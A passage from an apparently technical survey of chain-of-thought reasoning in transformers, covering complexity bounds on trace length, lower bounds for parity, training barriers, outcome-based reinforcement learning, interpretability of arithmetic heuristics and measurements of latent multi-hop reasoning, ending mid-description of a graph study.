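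Simulating a program through a Turing machine can take on the order of t² tokens, since the head may have to cross the whole tape for every memory access. For a million instructions on an input of up to a million tokens, w is 21. With two blocks per instruction, the direct simulation needs 91 tokens per instruction, or 91 million in total, compared with a trillion for t². The direct traces are still long by practical standards. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of a real model's maximum text length, which is enough for about 4,300 such instructions if the input is short.

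The construction needs vectors with a length on the order of log²(n + t), so longer inputs require a wider network with additional weights. Strictly speaking, it gives a family of networks rather than one network that runs a general algorithm. Li, Svete and colleagues also give two fixed-width versions, but both change the architecture. In one, the model passes a vector of real numbers to the next step along with each token. In the other, an extra layer updates a running state from position to position. Both changes help the network convert between the written bits of a number and its internal code for that number, Merrill and Sabharwal's φ. It is an open question whether an ordinary fixed-width transformer can simulate a Word RAM this efficiently.

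The weights also contain the program, with a separate group of attention heads for each line. A network built to sort can therefore only sort. A network can run other programs only if its built-in program is an interpreter that reads them from the input. Nobody expects training to produce weights of exactly this form.

### Trace length and computing power

The simulations show the following about what a transformer with a fixed number of layers can do on inputs of length n. The entries for what it cannot do without a long trace depend on the usual conjectures about complexity classes.

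| Length of the trace | What the model can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| no trace | only problems in TC0 | multiplication |
| about log n tokens | little or nothing more | none known |
| about n tokens | every task for a machine with a fixed number of states | five cups |
| about n² tokens | also reachability in graphs with one-way links | finding out whether a path exists |
| any polynomial in n | exactly the problems in P | evaluating an arbitrary circuit |

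A logarithmic trace adds so little because a circuit can try all possible traces in parallel. If each token is a 0 or a 1, there are only n different traces of length log₂ n. For each trace, the circuit checks whether every token is the one the network would write at that point. Exactly one trace passes, and the circuit takes the answer from it. This adds only constant depth. Li, Liu and colleagues use this argument to show that the model stays inside TC0 if its numbers have a fixed decimal point, or inside AC0 if they have a constant number of bits. Merrill and Sabharwal prove a weaker limit, the class L, but they too could not find a problem for which a logarithmic trace helps. For a trace of n tokens, the same circuit would have to try 2ⁿ possibilities.

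Li, Liu and colleagues also show that a transformer that writes T tokens can evaluate any circuit of T gates. Each token is the output of one gate. The position encoding specifies the next gate's type and the locations of its two inputs. Attention fetches the two values, and the feed-forward part combines them. For the circuit "x₂ AND NOT x₁", with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the model first writes 1, the value of NOT x₁, and then writes 1 again for the AND. A deep circuit needs no more tokens than a shallow one with the same number of gates, because every gate gets its own forward pass. The numbers inside the network can have a constant number of bits, but its vectors must grow logarithmically with the number of positions to distinguish them all. This construction allows a different network for every input length, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal's result about P does not.

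The n² tokens for reachability come from Merrill and Sabharwal's Turing machine simulation. An ordinary computer can decide reachability in time proportional to the size of the graph, by following links outward from the starting point and marking every point it visits. Running this search with the Word RAM construction shortens the trace to about n · log n tokens, but requires the extra network width.

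Merrill and Sabharwal also show a limit on what a trace can add. An ordinary algorithm can simulate a transformer that writes t tokens on an input of length n in about t² + n² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is because each of the t passes after the input attends to all the text so far. A trace thus gives a transformer roughly the power of a conventional program with a similar running time, and no more. A problem that takes exponential time on a conventional computer would need an exponentially long trace.

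### How short a trace can be

These constructions show that a certain number of tokens is enough, but another model might need fewer. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, prove minimum lengths for a simplified transformer in which every attention head selects exactly one position. Their main example is parity, which is whether a string of N bits contains an even or odd number of ones. A model can solve it in N tokens by writing the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on. They show that no trace can be shorter than this by more than a constant factor.

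The proof that parity needs a long trace can't rely only on the fact that each head reads one bit while the answer depends on all of them. Whether all bits are 1 also depends on every bit, yet a single head can decide it by attending to a 0 if there is one, because the position it selects depends on the whole input. The proof therefore has to show that no similar method works for parity. It first fixes some of the input bits so that the attention heads select them, as the head in the simpler example selects a 0. If these bits are well chosen, each internal vector then depends on at most c of the remaining bits, where c is a constant. Fixing another c · H · L bits per written token, for a network with L layers of H heads, determines the whole trace and the answer. If the trace is much shorter than the input, some bits are still free. Flipping any one of them changes the parity but not the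 network's answer, so the answer is wrong for one of the bit's two values.

The same method shows that the trace must grow at least in proportion to the input's length for multiplication, finding the median of a list and graph reachability. Any task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do is either in AC0, in which case the model needs no trace, or requires a trace that grows in proportion to the input's length. The five-cups task is in the second group. These results don't depend on any unproven conjecture.

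However, the results depend on hard attention. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that practical models use softmax attention, which spreads its weight over many positions and can therefore take averages. In principle, a transformer with softmax attention can count the ones in a single pass and answer the parity question without a trace. Amiri and colleagues defend their assumption by pointing out that heads in trained language models often focus on a few positions. That makes hard attention a reasonable approximation, but theorems that assume it do not necessarily hold for real models.

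Their experiments are limited but agree with the theory. They trained transformers on strings of up to 500 bits and shortened the trace by keeping only every k-th intermediate parity. The models succeeded as long as k was at most about 3. They also found that two reasoning-trained models, DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini, wrote traces for parity that grew at least in proportion to the length of the input.

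### Experiments with small models

Feng and colleagues tested the theory on four tasks. One was arithmetic modulo a prime number, where a trace simplifies an expression one operation at a time. Modulo 11, for instance,

2 × (3 + 4) − 5 = 2 × 7 − 5 = 3 − 5 = 9

A model with five layers of fixed width can provably write out the steps for evaluating an expression of any length, given values with logarithmically many bits. No model with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width can answer directly for expressions of every length unless TC0 equals NC1. Four layers are enough to write out the steps for the second task, solving systems of linear equations.

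The other two tasks involve dynamic programming, a method that solves a large problem by filling in a table of smaller ones. An example is edit distance, the lowest cost of turning one string into another by inserting, deleting and replacing letters. Let D(j, k) be the cost of turning the first j letters of one string into the first k letters of the other. Then

D(j, k) = min{ D(j, k−1) + a, D(j−1, k) + b, D(j−1, k−1) + c }

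where a, b and c are the costs of an insertion, a deletion and a replacement, and c counts as 0 if the two letters are the same. Each entry needs only three earlier ones. Two strings of 20 letters give a table of 441 entries, which the model can write down one after another. The fourth task was to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers.

Feng and colleagues trained small transformers on a million examples for each task and difficulty level. The expressions had four to six operators, the systems of equations had three to five variables, the lists had up to 100 numbers and the strings averaged up to 20 letters. Three-layer models that wrote a trace were almost perfect on all four tasks, while models that answered directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, even with five layers. In another test, a three-layer model trained on expressions with 1 to 15 operators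 still did well on expressions with 16 to 18.

These results show that small models can learn to write the traces, but they are weak evidence for the theoretical limit on direct answers. That limit concerns inputs of unbounded length, and an expression with six operators is very short. The direct models' failure shows that training did not find a good solution in networks of this size, but one could still exist. Success with three additional operators is also a modest case of length generalization.

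The gap might instead arise because the written trace contains more information about the task, not because it allows more serial computation. A model trained on written steps gets many correct intermediate results for each problem, while a model trained on answers alone gets only one result. Li, Liu and colleagues controlled for this with what they call the hint condition, in which the network trained on the same intermediate results as in the chain-of-thought condition but had to produce them all in one pass, without reading any of them back.

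They compared the conditions on four tasks. In modular addition, the network adds a list of numbers and gives the remainder after division by, say, 7. This task is in TC0. The other three are inherently serial according to standard conjectures. In the first, the network composes rearrangements of five objects, as in the cups game. In the second, iterated squaring, it repeatedly squares a number and keeps only the remainder modulo a prime p. In the third, it finds the output of a random circuit.

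| Task | Believed to be serial | Hint, without reading back | With a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | no | good at moderate lengths | better, especially on long lists |
| Rearranging five objects | yes | mostly about 20%, which is chance | solved |
| Iterated squaring | yes | much worse than with a trace, especially with few layers | solved, even with one layer |
| Circuit evaluation | yes | much worse than with a trace, especially with few layers | solved once the network exceeds a small depth |

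Networks trained on the answers alone did even worse than those with hints, so the extra information helps, but it does not account for most of the gain on the serial tasks. A trace counted as correct only if the network predicted every token in it correctly.

The networks were small, with vectors of 512 numbers, and each trained for a million steps on batches of 64 new examples. Li, Liu and colleagues trained a separate network for each input length, so the experiment does not show that any network learned a procedure for all lengths. Iterated squaring was also easier than the version cryptographers rely on, which uses the product of two large secret primes as its modulus. If the modulus is a known prime p, one can shorten the calculation by replacing the huge exponent with its remainder after division by p − 1. The results for the cups and the circuits don't have this weakness.

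### Length without content

In all the constructions above, the model writes tokens that depend on results it has just computed. A long trace may lack this property. Suppose a model writes a hundred dots before every answer. Since the dots are always the same, someone could append them to the question in advance, and the network would produce the same answer in a single forward pass over the longer input. Such filler tokens give the network more positions where it can compute in parallel, but no additional serial steps.

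This is why a transformer with polynomial padding stays inside TC0 and probably still cannot follow the cups through lists of every length. Filler can still help with work that divides into independent parts, such as checking all the combinations of points in the earlier construction for graph reachability. A network searching a list for three numbers that sum to zero could also use a separate position for each triple. The extra positions would allow more parallel work, but the number of layers would still limit how many results could build on each other.

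Amiri and colleagues found that, on parity, traces of dots helped much less than traces of intermediate parities, even when the dots far outnumbered the input bits. Parity is in TC0, so the theory about serial problems does not explain this result. The cause may be the difficulty of learning parity, or the limits of attention heads that focus on single positions.

Li, Liu and colleagues suggest that their theory explains why rows of dots did not help in the experiment by Wei and colleagues, although the models' lack of training with dots is another possible reason. According to Li, Liu and colleagues, prompting with worked examples can help even when the steps in those examples are wrong. The content of the model's own trace may still matter in such cases, because a model that has seen faulty examples may write correct steps for the new question and rely on them for its answer.

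A token adds a serial step only if it carries a new result, however meaningful it looks. If every answer begins with a statement that the model will work step by step, that statement adds no more serial computation than a row of dots of the same length. But in the cups game, one digit per swap is enough to carry the whole computation forward.

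## Whether training finds the algorithm

The constructions in the last two sections set a network's weights by hand. Training starts from random weights and improves them by following the gradient, which measures how much the error on the training examples would change if a given weight moved slightly. Each update moves all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. This works if a partly correct network makes fewer errors than one that guesses. For some functions it makes no fewer, and training can then fail even though good weights exist.

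### Parity without intermediate targets

The standard example is a version of parity in which the answer depends on whether the number of ones among k of the d input bits is even or odd. The learner sees inputs and answers but must work out which k bits matter. Like ordinary parity, this problem is in TC0, and one forward pass can express it.

If three bits matter and the network uses only two of them, it does no better than if it used none. The third bit is 0 in half of the inputs and 1 in the other half, so the answer is "even" half of the time, whatever the first two bits are. In general, the error stays at 50% until the network uses all k bits, so small improvements in the weights do not lower it.

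Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, start from an earlier theorem that puts a number on this. If one writes the bits as +1 and −1, the answer is the product of the relevant bits. Products over two different sets of bits agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. Let |H| be the number of possible sets, and let F² be a bound on the mean squared size of the gradient of the model's output. From one hidden set to another, the gradient of the error then varies with a variance of at most

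F² / |H|

When 32 of the 64 bits are relevant, |H| is about 1.8 × 10¹⁸, so the choice of hidden set typically changes the gradient by less than a billionth of F. In a sample of 100,000 inputs, unrelated parities have correlations of about 0.003 by chance, which is millions of times larger than that change.

Kim and Suzuki extend the theorem to finite samples. They prove that no polynomial number of updates is enough if the sample is exponentially large and the gradients contain a tiny error. For samples of polynomial size, they rule out learning only within a certain polynomial number of updates. The proof assumes that the error is worst-case and that training averages over the examples without comparing them. An averaged gradient contains little information about the relevant bits, even though the data contain enough to find them. Gaussian elimination, the usual method for solving systems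 of linear equations, compares examples and finds the bits from about d of them in about d³ steps.

Written steps can solve this problem if the training data include their correct values. In Kim and Suzuki's setup, the steps multiply the relevant bits in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, until one product remains. Eight relevant bits give four products, then two, then one. Suppose the target for the first step is x₁ · x₄. Multiplying this target by x₁ · x₄ gives 1 in every training example, while multiplying it by any other pair of bits gives an average close to 0. With 64 bits, training has to find one pair among 2,016, and the gradient now distinguishes it from the others.

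Kim and Suzuki prove that a single update is enough to train a one-layer transformer, given somewhat more than d² examples. During training, the network receives the correct earlier results instead of its own, a method known as teacher forcing. A fixed function already turns the average of two bits into their product, so the network only has to learn which two positions each step needs.

In Kim and Suzuki's experiments, the inputs had 64 bits and the networks trained on 100,000 examples. With 32 relevant bits, one network went through all 31 intermediate steps but received a target only for the final answer. It did no better than guessing, even though it had all the serial computation it needed, and neither did a network with several layers. When Kim and Suzuki added targets for every step but made the network build on its own earlier results, its steps improved but its final answers did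 not, because an error in a low-level product carries into every product that depends on it. With teacher forcing, the network solved the task. It also succeeded without teacher forcing when a filter blanked out the later steps until the earlier ones became informative.

### How many tokens the answer depends on

The argument about parity needs a huge family of equally likely targets, so it does not apply to a single fixed task, such as deciding whether two points in a graph are connected. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, propose a measure for such tasks, which they call the globality degree. It is the smallest number of input tokens that one has to read together to do noticeably better than guessing, if one also knows how often each token occurs. Formally, it is the size of the smallest set S of positions with

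I(X_S, C; Y) ≥ 1/nᶜ for some constant c

where X_S stands for the tokens at those positions, C for the token counts, Y for the answer and I for mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. The parity of k bits out of n has a globality degree of k if k is at most n/2. The parity of all n bits is easy by this measure, because the counts alone give the answer.

The main example is a graph of 2n points that forms either one ring or two separate rings of n points each. The task is to decide whether two given points are connected. In the single ring, they lie exactly opposite each other. Looking at only n − 1 of the links reveals the same kinds of fragments in both cases, so the globality degree is at least n.

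Abbe and colleagues trained transformers with 10, 25 and 85 million parameters on this task, and the number of training steps needed grew roughly exponentially with n. The smallest network did not learn the task for n = 7 within 100,000 steps of 512 new examples each. But on random graphs with 24 points and 24 links, a transformer reached more than 80% accuracy after about 2,000 steps. Further tests suggested that it relied on shortcuts, such as the number of links at each point. Using the number of links is a heuristic in the sense of the first section, and it does not help on the ring task, where every point has exactly two links.

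Abbe and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary transformer, trained from random weights, can efficiently learn to do better than chance if and only if the task's globality degree stays constant as inputs grow. A single pass can express functions that depend on all the input tokens, but under this conjecture training can't efficiently find them unless a few of the tokens give some information about the answer. They proved only that efficient learning fails when the degree grows, and only for a variant of the task with three rings, assuming attention in both directions and gradients averaged over all possible inputs.

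The same proof shows that the barrier remains when a transformer writes a scratchpad of polynomial length without any targets for its contents. Suitable targets remove the barrier. For parity, the trace can list running parities, as in the previous section, so each entry depends on only two earlier tokens. For the rings, it can list the points on a walk from one of the two given points, which lowers the globality degree to 3. Transformers learned both tasks easily with these traces.

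### What the traces supply

Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, shows how little the network has to contribute if the traces are detailed enough. His theorem concerns linear predictors, which have no attention and no hidden layers. For each possible next token, a linear predictor computes a weighted sum over the earlier tokens, and it then picks the token with the highest sum. Such a predictor cannot even compute XOR in one step, which is 1 if exactly one of two bits a and b is 1. With one written step z, it can:

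z = 1 if a + b ≥ 2, otherwise 0

answer = 1 if a + b − 2z ≥ 1, otherwise 0

If both bits are 1, then z is 1 and the last sum is 0, so the answer is 0. Each written token acts as one gate, as in the previous section's circuit construction, so a long enough trace can reproduce any computer program with only a polynomial increase in computation.

Linear predictors are also easy to train. Since the training data contain the correct earlier tokens, learning a trace of T tokens amounts to solving T separate linear classification problems, which standard methods do efficiently. The chance of an error anywhere in the trace stays below ε if each classifier errs with probability below ε/T. Malach concludes that, for every efficiently computable function and every input length, a linear predictor can learn to approximate the function from a suitable set of traces.

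He stresses that the difficulty of learning has not disappeared. Someone has to provide traces of the program's internal computation, and these may be very long. Malach calls the number of intermediate tokens a task requires its length complexity, and he shows that shorter traces can make learning harder. For the parity of up to n bits, steps that combine k bits at a time shorten the trace to about n/k tokens, but the cost of learning a single step by gradient methods grows exponentially with k. (Developers can also start with complete traces and remove the steps gradually, a method that matters for multiplication.)

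Malach trained a 775-million-parameter network without attention on traces that spelled out the long multiplication of two four-digit numbers. The training data covered 75% of all pairs. On 1,000 of the remaining pairs, the network got 96.9% of the products exactly right, the same share as a fine-tuned transformer with 7 billion parameters in an earlier study. The comparison is loose because Malach's traces were more detailed and his vocabulary had a single token for each product of two digits.

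The proof of Malach's theorem generates the training data by running a predictor that already simulates the target program. The algorithm is therefore supplied in the traces, and the learner only has to infer the local rule that connects each token to the earlier ones. Inferring that rule can still take some discovery. Kim and Suzuki's training data give the values of the partial products but not the positions of the bits that go into them, so the network has to find those positions. But only someone who already knew the relevant bits could have written the data. *Position* (2025) conjectures that chain of thought helps in general by splitting a problem into parts that each depend on few variables.

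A language model's training text contains many worked solutions, so a correct trace may follow a method that a person wrote down. The model may still be executing an algorithm, just as people do when they use the long multiplication they learned in school. But the method's origin matters for claims about what training finds by itself.

Malach's theorem also leaves open whether the learner acquires a general algorithm. It assumes a fixed input length and a predictor with separate weights for every position in the trace, so its guarantee does not extend to longer inputs.

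### Longer problems than in training

Early attempts to make transformers generalize to longer inputs had little success, even with chain-of-thought traces. Abbe and colleagues report that in 2022 Anil, Wu and their co-workers got transformers to compute parity on inputs roughly ten bits longer than those in training, and that a later study extended addition from 10 digits to 12.

The ring task shows how training can fail to find the algorithm. Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer to write out the walk on graphs of 24 points, where the walk always took 6 steps. It soon became perfect on such graphs but failed on graphs of the same size that needed 12 steps. The rule for a single step was the same in both cases, but the network had learned it together with the number of steps.

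They then changed the trace format so that the network could use only what each step requires. The trace consists of a series of states, and the network computes each one from the question and the previous state alone:

s₁ = g(Q), s₂ = g(Q, s₁), s₃ = g(Q, s₂), ...

A mask hides all earlier states, and the network renumbers the positions so that every state appears to come directly after the question. With this format, which Abbe and colleagues call an inductive scratchpad, the network also handled the 12-step walks.

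The format also helped with parity and addition. Networks trained on up to 30 bits computed the parity of 50 to 55 bits, depending on the random starting weights. For addition, one version went from 10 digits in training to 18, and another, which used a less natural way of writing the input, went from 4 digits to 26. These results clearly improve on the earlier ones, but accuracy still breaks down once the input is long enough. The format also builds in another piece of human knowledge about the algorithm, namely that each step depends only on the last state.

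Huang and colleagues proved in 2025 that ordinary training can lead to a rule that works far beyond the training lengths. In their state-tracking task, every state has a name. For a ball under one of five cups, the prompt might contain

x₁ = swap(1, 2) of x₀, x₂ = swap(2, 3) of x₁, x₀ = 1

and the model then writes x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3. In each step, attention has to find the current value and the next action. Both stand next to the name of the current state, so the network can search for that name and does not need to know any positions. The feed-forward part then applies the action.

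How far this generalizes depends on how many actions lead from one state to another. On a clock with six hours, exactly one rotation leads from 2 to 5. If attention selects the wrong rotation, the result is usually wrong, so training makes attention concentrate sharply on the right one. Huang and colleagues prove that a network trained on tasks of one and two steps then solves tasks of up to about dᶜ steps, where d is the size of the vocabulary and c is a constant between 0 and 1.

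With five cups, 24 of the 120 possible rearrangements move the ball from place 2 to place 5. A wrong rearrangement therefore gives the right place in a fifth of cases, so training does less to focus attention on the correct one. In longer prompts, the many irrelevant entries then receive too much attention. For this task, the proof guarantees only that the network can handle about twice the training length.

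Self-training extends this range. The network solves problems twice as long as those in its last round of training, then trains on its own traces as if they were correct, and repeats. After a number of rounds proportional to log d, it can solve the longest problems for which there are enough names.

The proof relies on strong simplifications. The network has one layer and no position encoding, most of its attention weights stay at zero, and the vocabulary grows without limit. The feed-forward part trains first, on single steps, and attention trains afterward.

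Huang and colleagues ran less restricted experiments, though their network also had a single layer. After training on five-step problems, it solved the clock task almost perfectly for up to 160 steps. Its range was much shorter on the five-cups task until self-training on 10, 20 and 40 steps extended it to 160. A trace counted as correct only if every state in it was right. Without retraining, the network reached 160 steps only on the clock task, which is in TC0 and so does not need a trace in principle. The five-cups task probably does need one. Huang and colleagues suspect that position encodings, which most language models use, cause many of the failures on longer inputs.

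### Proofs and puzzles

Results for large pretrained models are mixed. *Boule or Baguette?* (Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan, 2026) compared traces with direct answers on the task of deciding whether a statement in propositional logic is true, using a set of more than 23 million statements. One group of models learned to write a complete, computer-checkable proof before giving the verdict, and the other learned to give only the verdict. The models came from the Qwen2.5-Coder, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families and had up to 32 billion parameters. All of them were trained on statements with proofs of up to the median length and tested on statements with longer proofs.

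The models that wrote proofs usually did better on unrestricted statements and on statements made only of if-then connections. These types are varied, and their proofs are comparatively short. The models that wrote proofs did worse on two narrower types. In one, the model only had to check whether a claim appears in a list. The other consisted of pigeonhole problems, which ask whether some pigeons must share a hole if each may use only certain holes. There, direct answers beat written proofs by as much as 50 percentage points for a model with 7 billion parameters.

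Tong and colleagues found that the models with proofs generally made fewer wrong judgments but often never reached a verdict. The pigeonhole proofs can be exponentially long, and they include the dead ends of a systematic search. Deciding whether every pigeon can have its own hole doesn't require such a proof, because this is a matching problem, which standard algorithms solve quickly. The demonstrated traces thus commit the model to a very slow procedure. A high score for direct answers doesn't show that those models found a fast algorithm, since heuristics could also answer many yes-or-no questions correctly. Correct verdicts did not always come with valid proofs either.

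*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned two much smaller pretrained transformers, T5-small (60 million parameters) and GPT-2 (124 million), on the shortest solutions to four puzzles. Each network saw only the current state and the goal and had to write the next state, so the format already had the main property of the inductive scratchpad. Training used puzzles of sizes 1 to 7, and the harder test used sizes 8 to 10. The table gives the best result for each puzzle.

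| Puzzle | Puzzles of sizes 1–7 | Solved, sizes 1–7 (not in training) | Solved, sizes 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block World (restacking blocks) | 549 | 97.27% | 81.00% |
| Tower of Hanoi | 42 | 11.11% | 0% |
| Checkers Jumping | 2,700 | 1.11% | 0.10% |
| River Crossing | 630 | 0% | 0% |

In Block World, T5-small's accuracy fell gradually, to 84% at sizes 8 and 9 and 75% at size 10. Mannem and colleagues take this as a sign that the network learned a rule and did not just memorize solutions. They attribute the difference between the puzzles partly to how much of the state a move depends on. Moving a block only requires checking the top of a stack, while a move in River Crossing requires checking everyone's safety. They also note that long solutions leave more room for errors, and the Tower of Hanoi with N disks requires 2ᴺ − 1 moves.

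However, solution length can't be the main reason for the failure on the Tower of Hanoi. The only puzzle the network solved in validation had one disk, and the solution with two disks has just three moves. A lack of data is a more likely cause, since there were only 42 puzzles for training and validation together. Mannem and colleagues argue that the puzzle needs a recursive decomposition that a mapping from one state to the next cannot represent. But a short iterative rule also solves it, so the current state can determine the next move. These networks did not learn the rule from these data, but that is weak evidence about whether it can be learned.

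Failures such as the ring walks in the original format and the pigeonhole proofs are consistent with models merely imitating demonstrated traces, and only for problems close to those in training. Many of the experiments used tiny networks and little data, which weakens the evidence from the puzzle study more than that from the study of proofs, which included models with billions of parameters. The successes are harder to reconcile with pure imitation. Models using the inductive scratchpad and the networks of Huang and colleagues both produced correct traces longer than any in their training data, and the five-step training problems in the clock task were as small as those in many failed experiments. The format of the trace and the way the network finds information in it seem to matter at least as much as scale.

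All these models learned from finished traces. Tong and colleagues caution that their results do not fully model systems that learn to write their own traces through reinforcement learning.

### Rewarding only the final answer

In reinforcement learning on final answers, the model learns from its own attempts. In a simple version, each trace it writes changes the weights in proportion to

(r − r̄) · ∇ log p(trace)

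where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, r̄ is the average reward, and p(trace) is the probability with which the model writes that trace. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient. If all attempts at a problem get the same reward, r − r̄ is zero and the model learns nothing from them. This happens when it always fails, but also when it always succeeds.

*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) trained four-layer transformers to track 32 successive rearrangements of five objects. When supervised training on traces had already brought a network to perfect accuracy, every attempt earned the full reward and reinforcement learning left the network unchanged. The researchers therefore stopped supervised training after 3,000 steps, while accuracy was still well below perfect, and followed it with 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning.

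Constant failure is the more serious obstacle to discovering an algorithm. Suppose a model has to follow a path through a graph and at first picks one of four links at random at each point. It will get a path of two links right once in 16 attempts on average, but a path of 20 links only about once in a trillion. If all the training problems are long, the model will almost never follow a correct path, so training will have almost no successes to reinforce.

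*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a very simple transformer with one linear layer, trained to traverse a graph with a reward that depends only on the final answer. The transformer cannot do this task without writing intermediate steps. The paper proves that it learns to move through the graph one point at a time if the training data contain enough problems that need few steps. The learned procedure also works on longer chains than those in training. If the share of problems that need few steps goes to zero, learning becomes infeasible.

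This is compatible with the barrier that Abbe and colleagues found for scratchpads without targets. Their ring task has no easy cases, because the two points are always n links apart if they are connected. In hidden parity, every answer depends on the same k bits, so no example is easier than the others. When the data include short paths, the model can answer some of the questions with a few tokens. Training can start by strengthening the steps used in those answers, which longer paths also require.

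So outcome rewards can produce a step-by-step algorithm that nobody demonstrated, at least in this simple setting. People then have to supply a checker and a good mix of problems, whereas supervised training needs someone who can write out the steps. But Ran-Milo and colleagues chose a task that rules out direct answers. In other tasks, a heuristic may solve most of the training problems, and rewarding the final answer strengthens that heuristic just as it would strengthen a correct algorithm. If the answer is yes or no, even random traces would be rewarded about half the time.

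Large language models rarely start reinforcement learning with random steps, because they have already trained on text that contains worked solutions. Their early attempts are therefore less likely to all fail. This earlier training also makes the results harder to interpret. If a model can carry out a procedure after reinforcement learning, its answers alone do not show whether the reward led it to a new algorithm or made it more likely to use one it had already learned from text.

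## What runs inside the network, with and without a trace

Answers alone rarely show which method a model used, so interpretability researchers change part of the activity inside the network and measure the effect on the output. When models answer directly, researchers have mostly found partial rules and short chains of hidden steps. They have found mechanisms closer to an algorithm in small models that write a trace.

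### Arithmetic in a direct answer

Nikankin and colleagues, whose "bag of heuristics" the first section described, studied four models with no special training in arithmetic: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Llama3-8B represents every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so the prompt "226 − 68 =" has four tokens and the answer has one. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, the "=" token. The feed-forward parts of the middle and upper layers then produce the answer. Simple classifiers trained to predict the answer from the internal vectors succeeded only at the last position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onward.

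The components that take part in a computation are called a circuit. To measure how much the arithmetic circuit explains, the team kept it intact and disabled the rest of the network, by giving every other component its average activity over all arithmetic prompts. Let NL be the score of the right answer divided by the highest score of any answer. The share explained is then

F = (NL(circuit) − NL(nothing)) / (NL(whole model) − NL(nothing))

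where "nothing" means that averages replace every component. The first section's figure of 96% is the average of F over the four basic operations. All the test prompts were ones that the model answers correctly, so the figure describes its successes and not its mistakes.

About 200 neurons per feed-forward layer (1.5%) were enough to reproduce most of this behavior. One of them is the neuron from the first section that favors answers from 150 to 180. As a simplified example, suppose another favors answers from 140 to 165, and a third favors answers that end in 8. None of these rules alone determines the result of 226 − 68, but only 158 satisfies all three.

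Nikankin and colleagues listed such rules and compared them with the neurons' behavior. For each operation, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons matched at least one rule. When the researchers silenced all the neurons matching one rule, accuracy on prompts that the rule covers fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other prompts fell less. The loss was only partial because several rules support each answer. Silencing neurons from all the rules relevant to a prompt lowered accuracy much more. In Pythia-6.9B, silencing 25 such neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero.

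Prompts the model answered incorrectly had slightly more relevant neurons than prompts it answered correctly, but these neurons contributed less in total to the correct answer. The mistakes therefore did not come from a shortage of rules. In earlier versions of Pythia-6.9B, saved during its training, the heuristics built up gradually, with no sign that they had replaced some other method.

This is good evidence that these models don't subtract digit by digit. But since each number is a single token, the network never receives the digits separately, and Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models with one token per digit might work differently. The study also covers only numbers up to 1,000, so it cannot show how the models' method would extend to longer numbers.

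### Shortcuts and hidden steps

The five-cups game and parity are both tasks for an automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. A model that answers directly has to find the final state without writing down the intermediate states. According to earlier work by Liu and co-workers, summarized in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025), transformers do this for parity by counting the ones and then deciding whether the count is even or odd. Counting is a valid way to compute parity, but the trained networks failed when the number of ones was not among the counts they had seen in training, so they had not learned a rule that covers every count.

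Other shortcuts are unsound. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes a study by Lin and co-workers of models that did several arithmetic steps without writing them down. The models often treated the operations as if their order didn't matter, and their performance collapsed when the researchers shuffled the premises.

A single pass can also contain real intermediate steps. To answer which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death, the model has to find his age, 86, before it can look up the element, radon. Pan and colleagues report that Biran and co-workers traced two-step questions like this through the layers and found that early layers identify the intermediate item and later layers use it. Many wrong answers occurred because the network found the intermediate item too late, which left too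 few layers for the next step. This is the limit described in the section on written traces. Biran and co-workers then copied the result from a higher layer back into a lower one and ran the remaining layers again, which could correct the answer.

### How many dependent steps fit into a direct answer

Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, measured how long such chains of facts can be. He designed the questions so that guessing a common answer would succeed less than 5% of the time, and chose facts with little connection to each other so that the models could not have memorized the combination. The models had to answer immediately. The table shows results for two of them with and without filler, here the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question.

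| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, no filler | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

GPT-4, a much older model, got 9.7% and 3.9%. On chains of four facts, every model was at or near chance. Missing knowledge does not explain these results, at least for Claude Opus 4.5, which got 99.7% of the single facts right and 96.8% of the chains when it could write out its reasoning. The Gemini figures are less certain because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt counted answers with visible reasoning as wrong, but he still sees a slightly under 10% chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated the scores.

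How many steps a model manages also depends on the kind of step. When the prompt contained a table for each lookup and repeated the whole problem, Claude Opus 4.5 got chains of two and three lookups right every time and chains of four right more than 75% of the time. Recalling a fact from the weights may take more layers than finding an entry in the prompt. How the model learned the facts matters as well. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, a 2024 study of two-step questions, taught invented facts to models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with one they already knew.

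*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) uses a task that requires no outside knowledge. Each graph is a star, with several branches of equal length that start from one central point. The prompt lists the links and names the end of one branch, and the model must output the first point on that branch. Every branch looks the same from the center, so the model has to connect the two ends of the right one. Each additional link requires one more round of the same operation. Each model trained on branches of a single length and received feedback only on its final answer.

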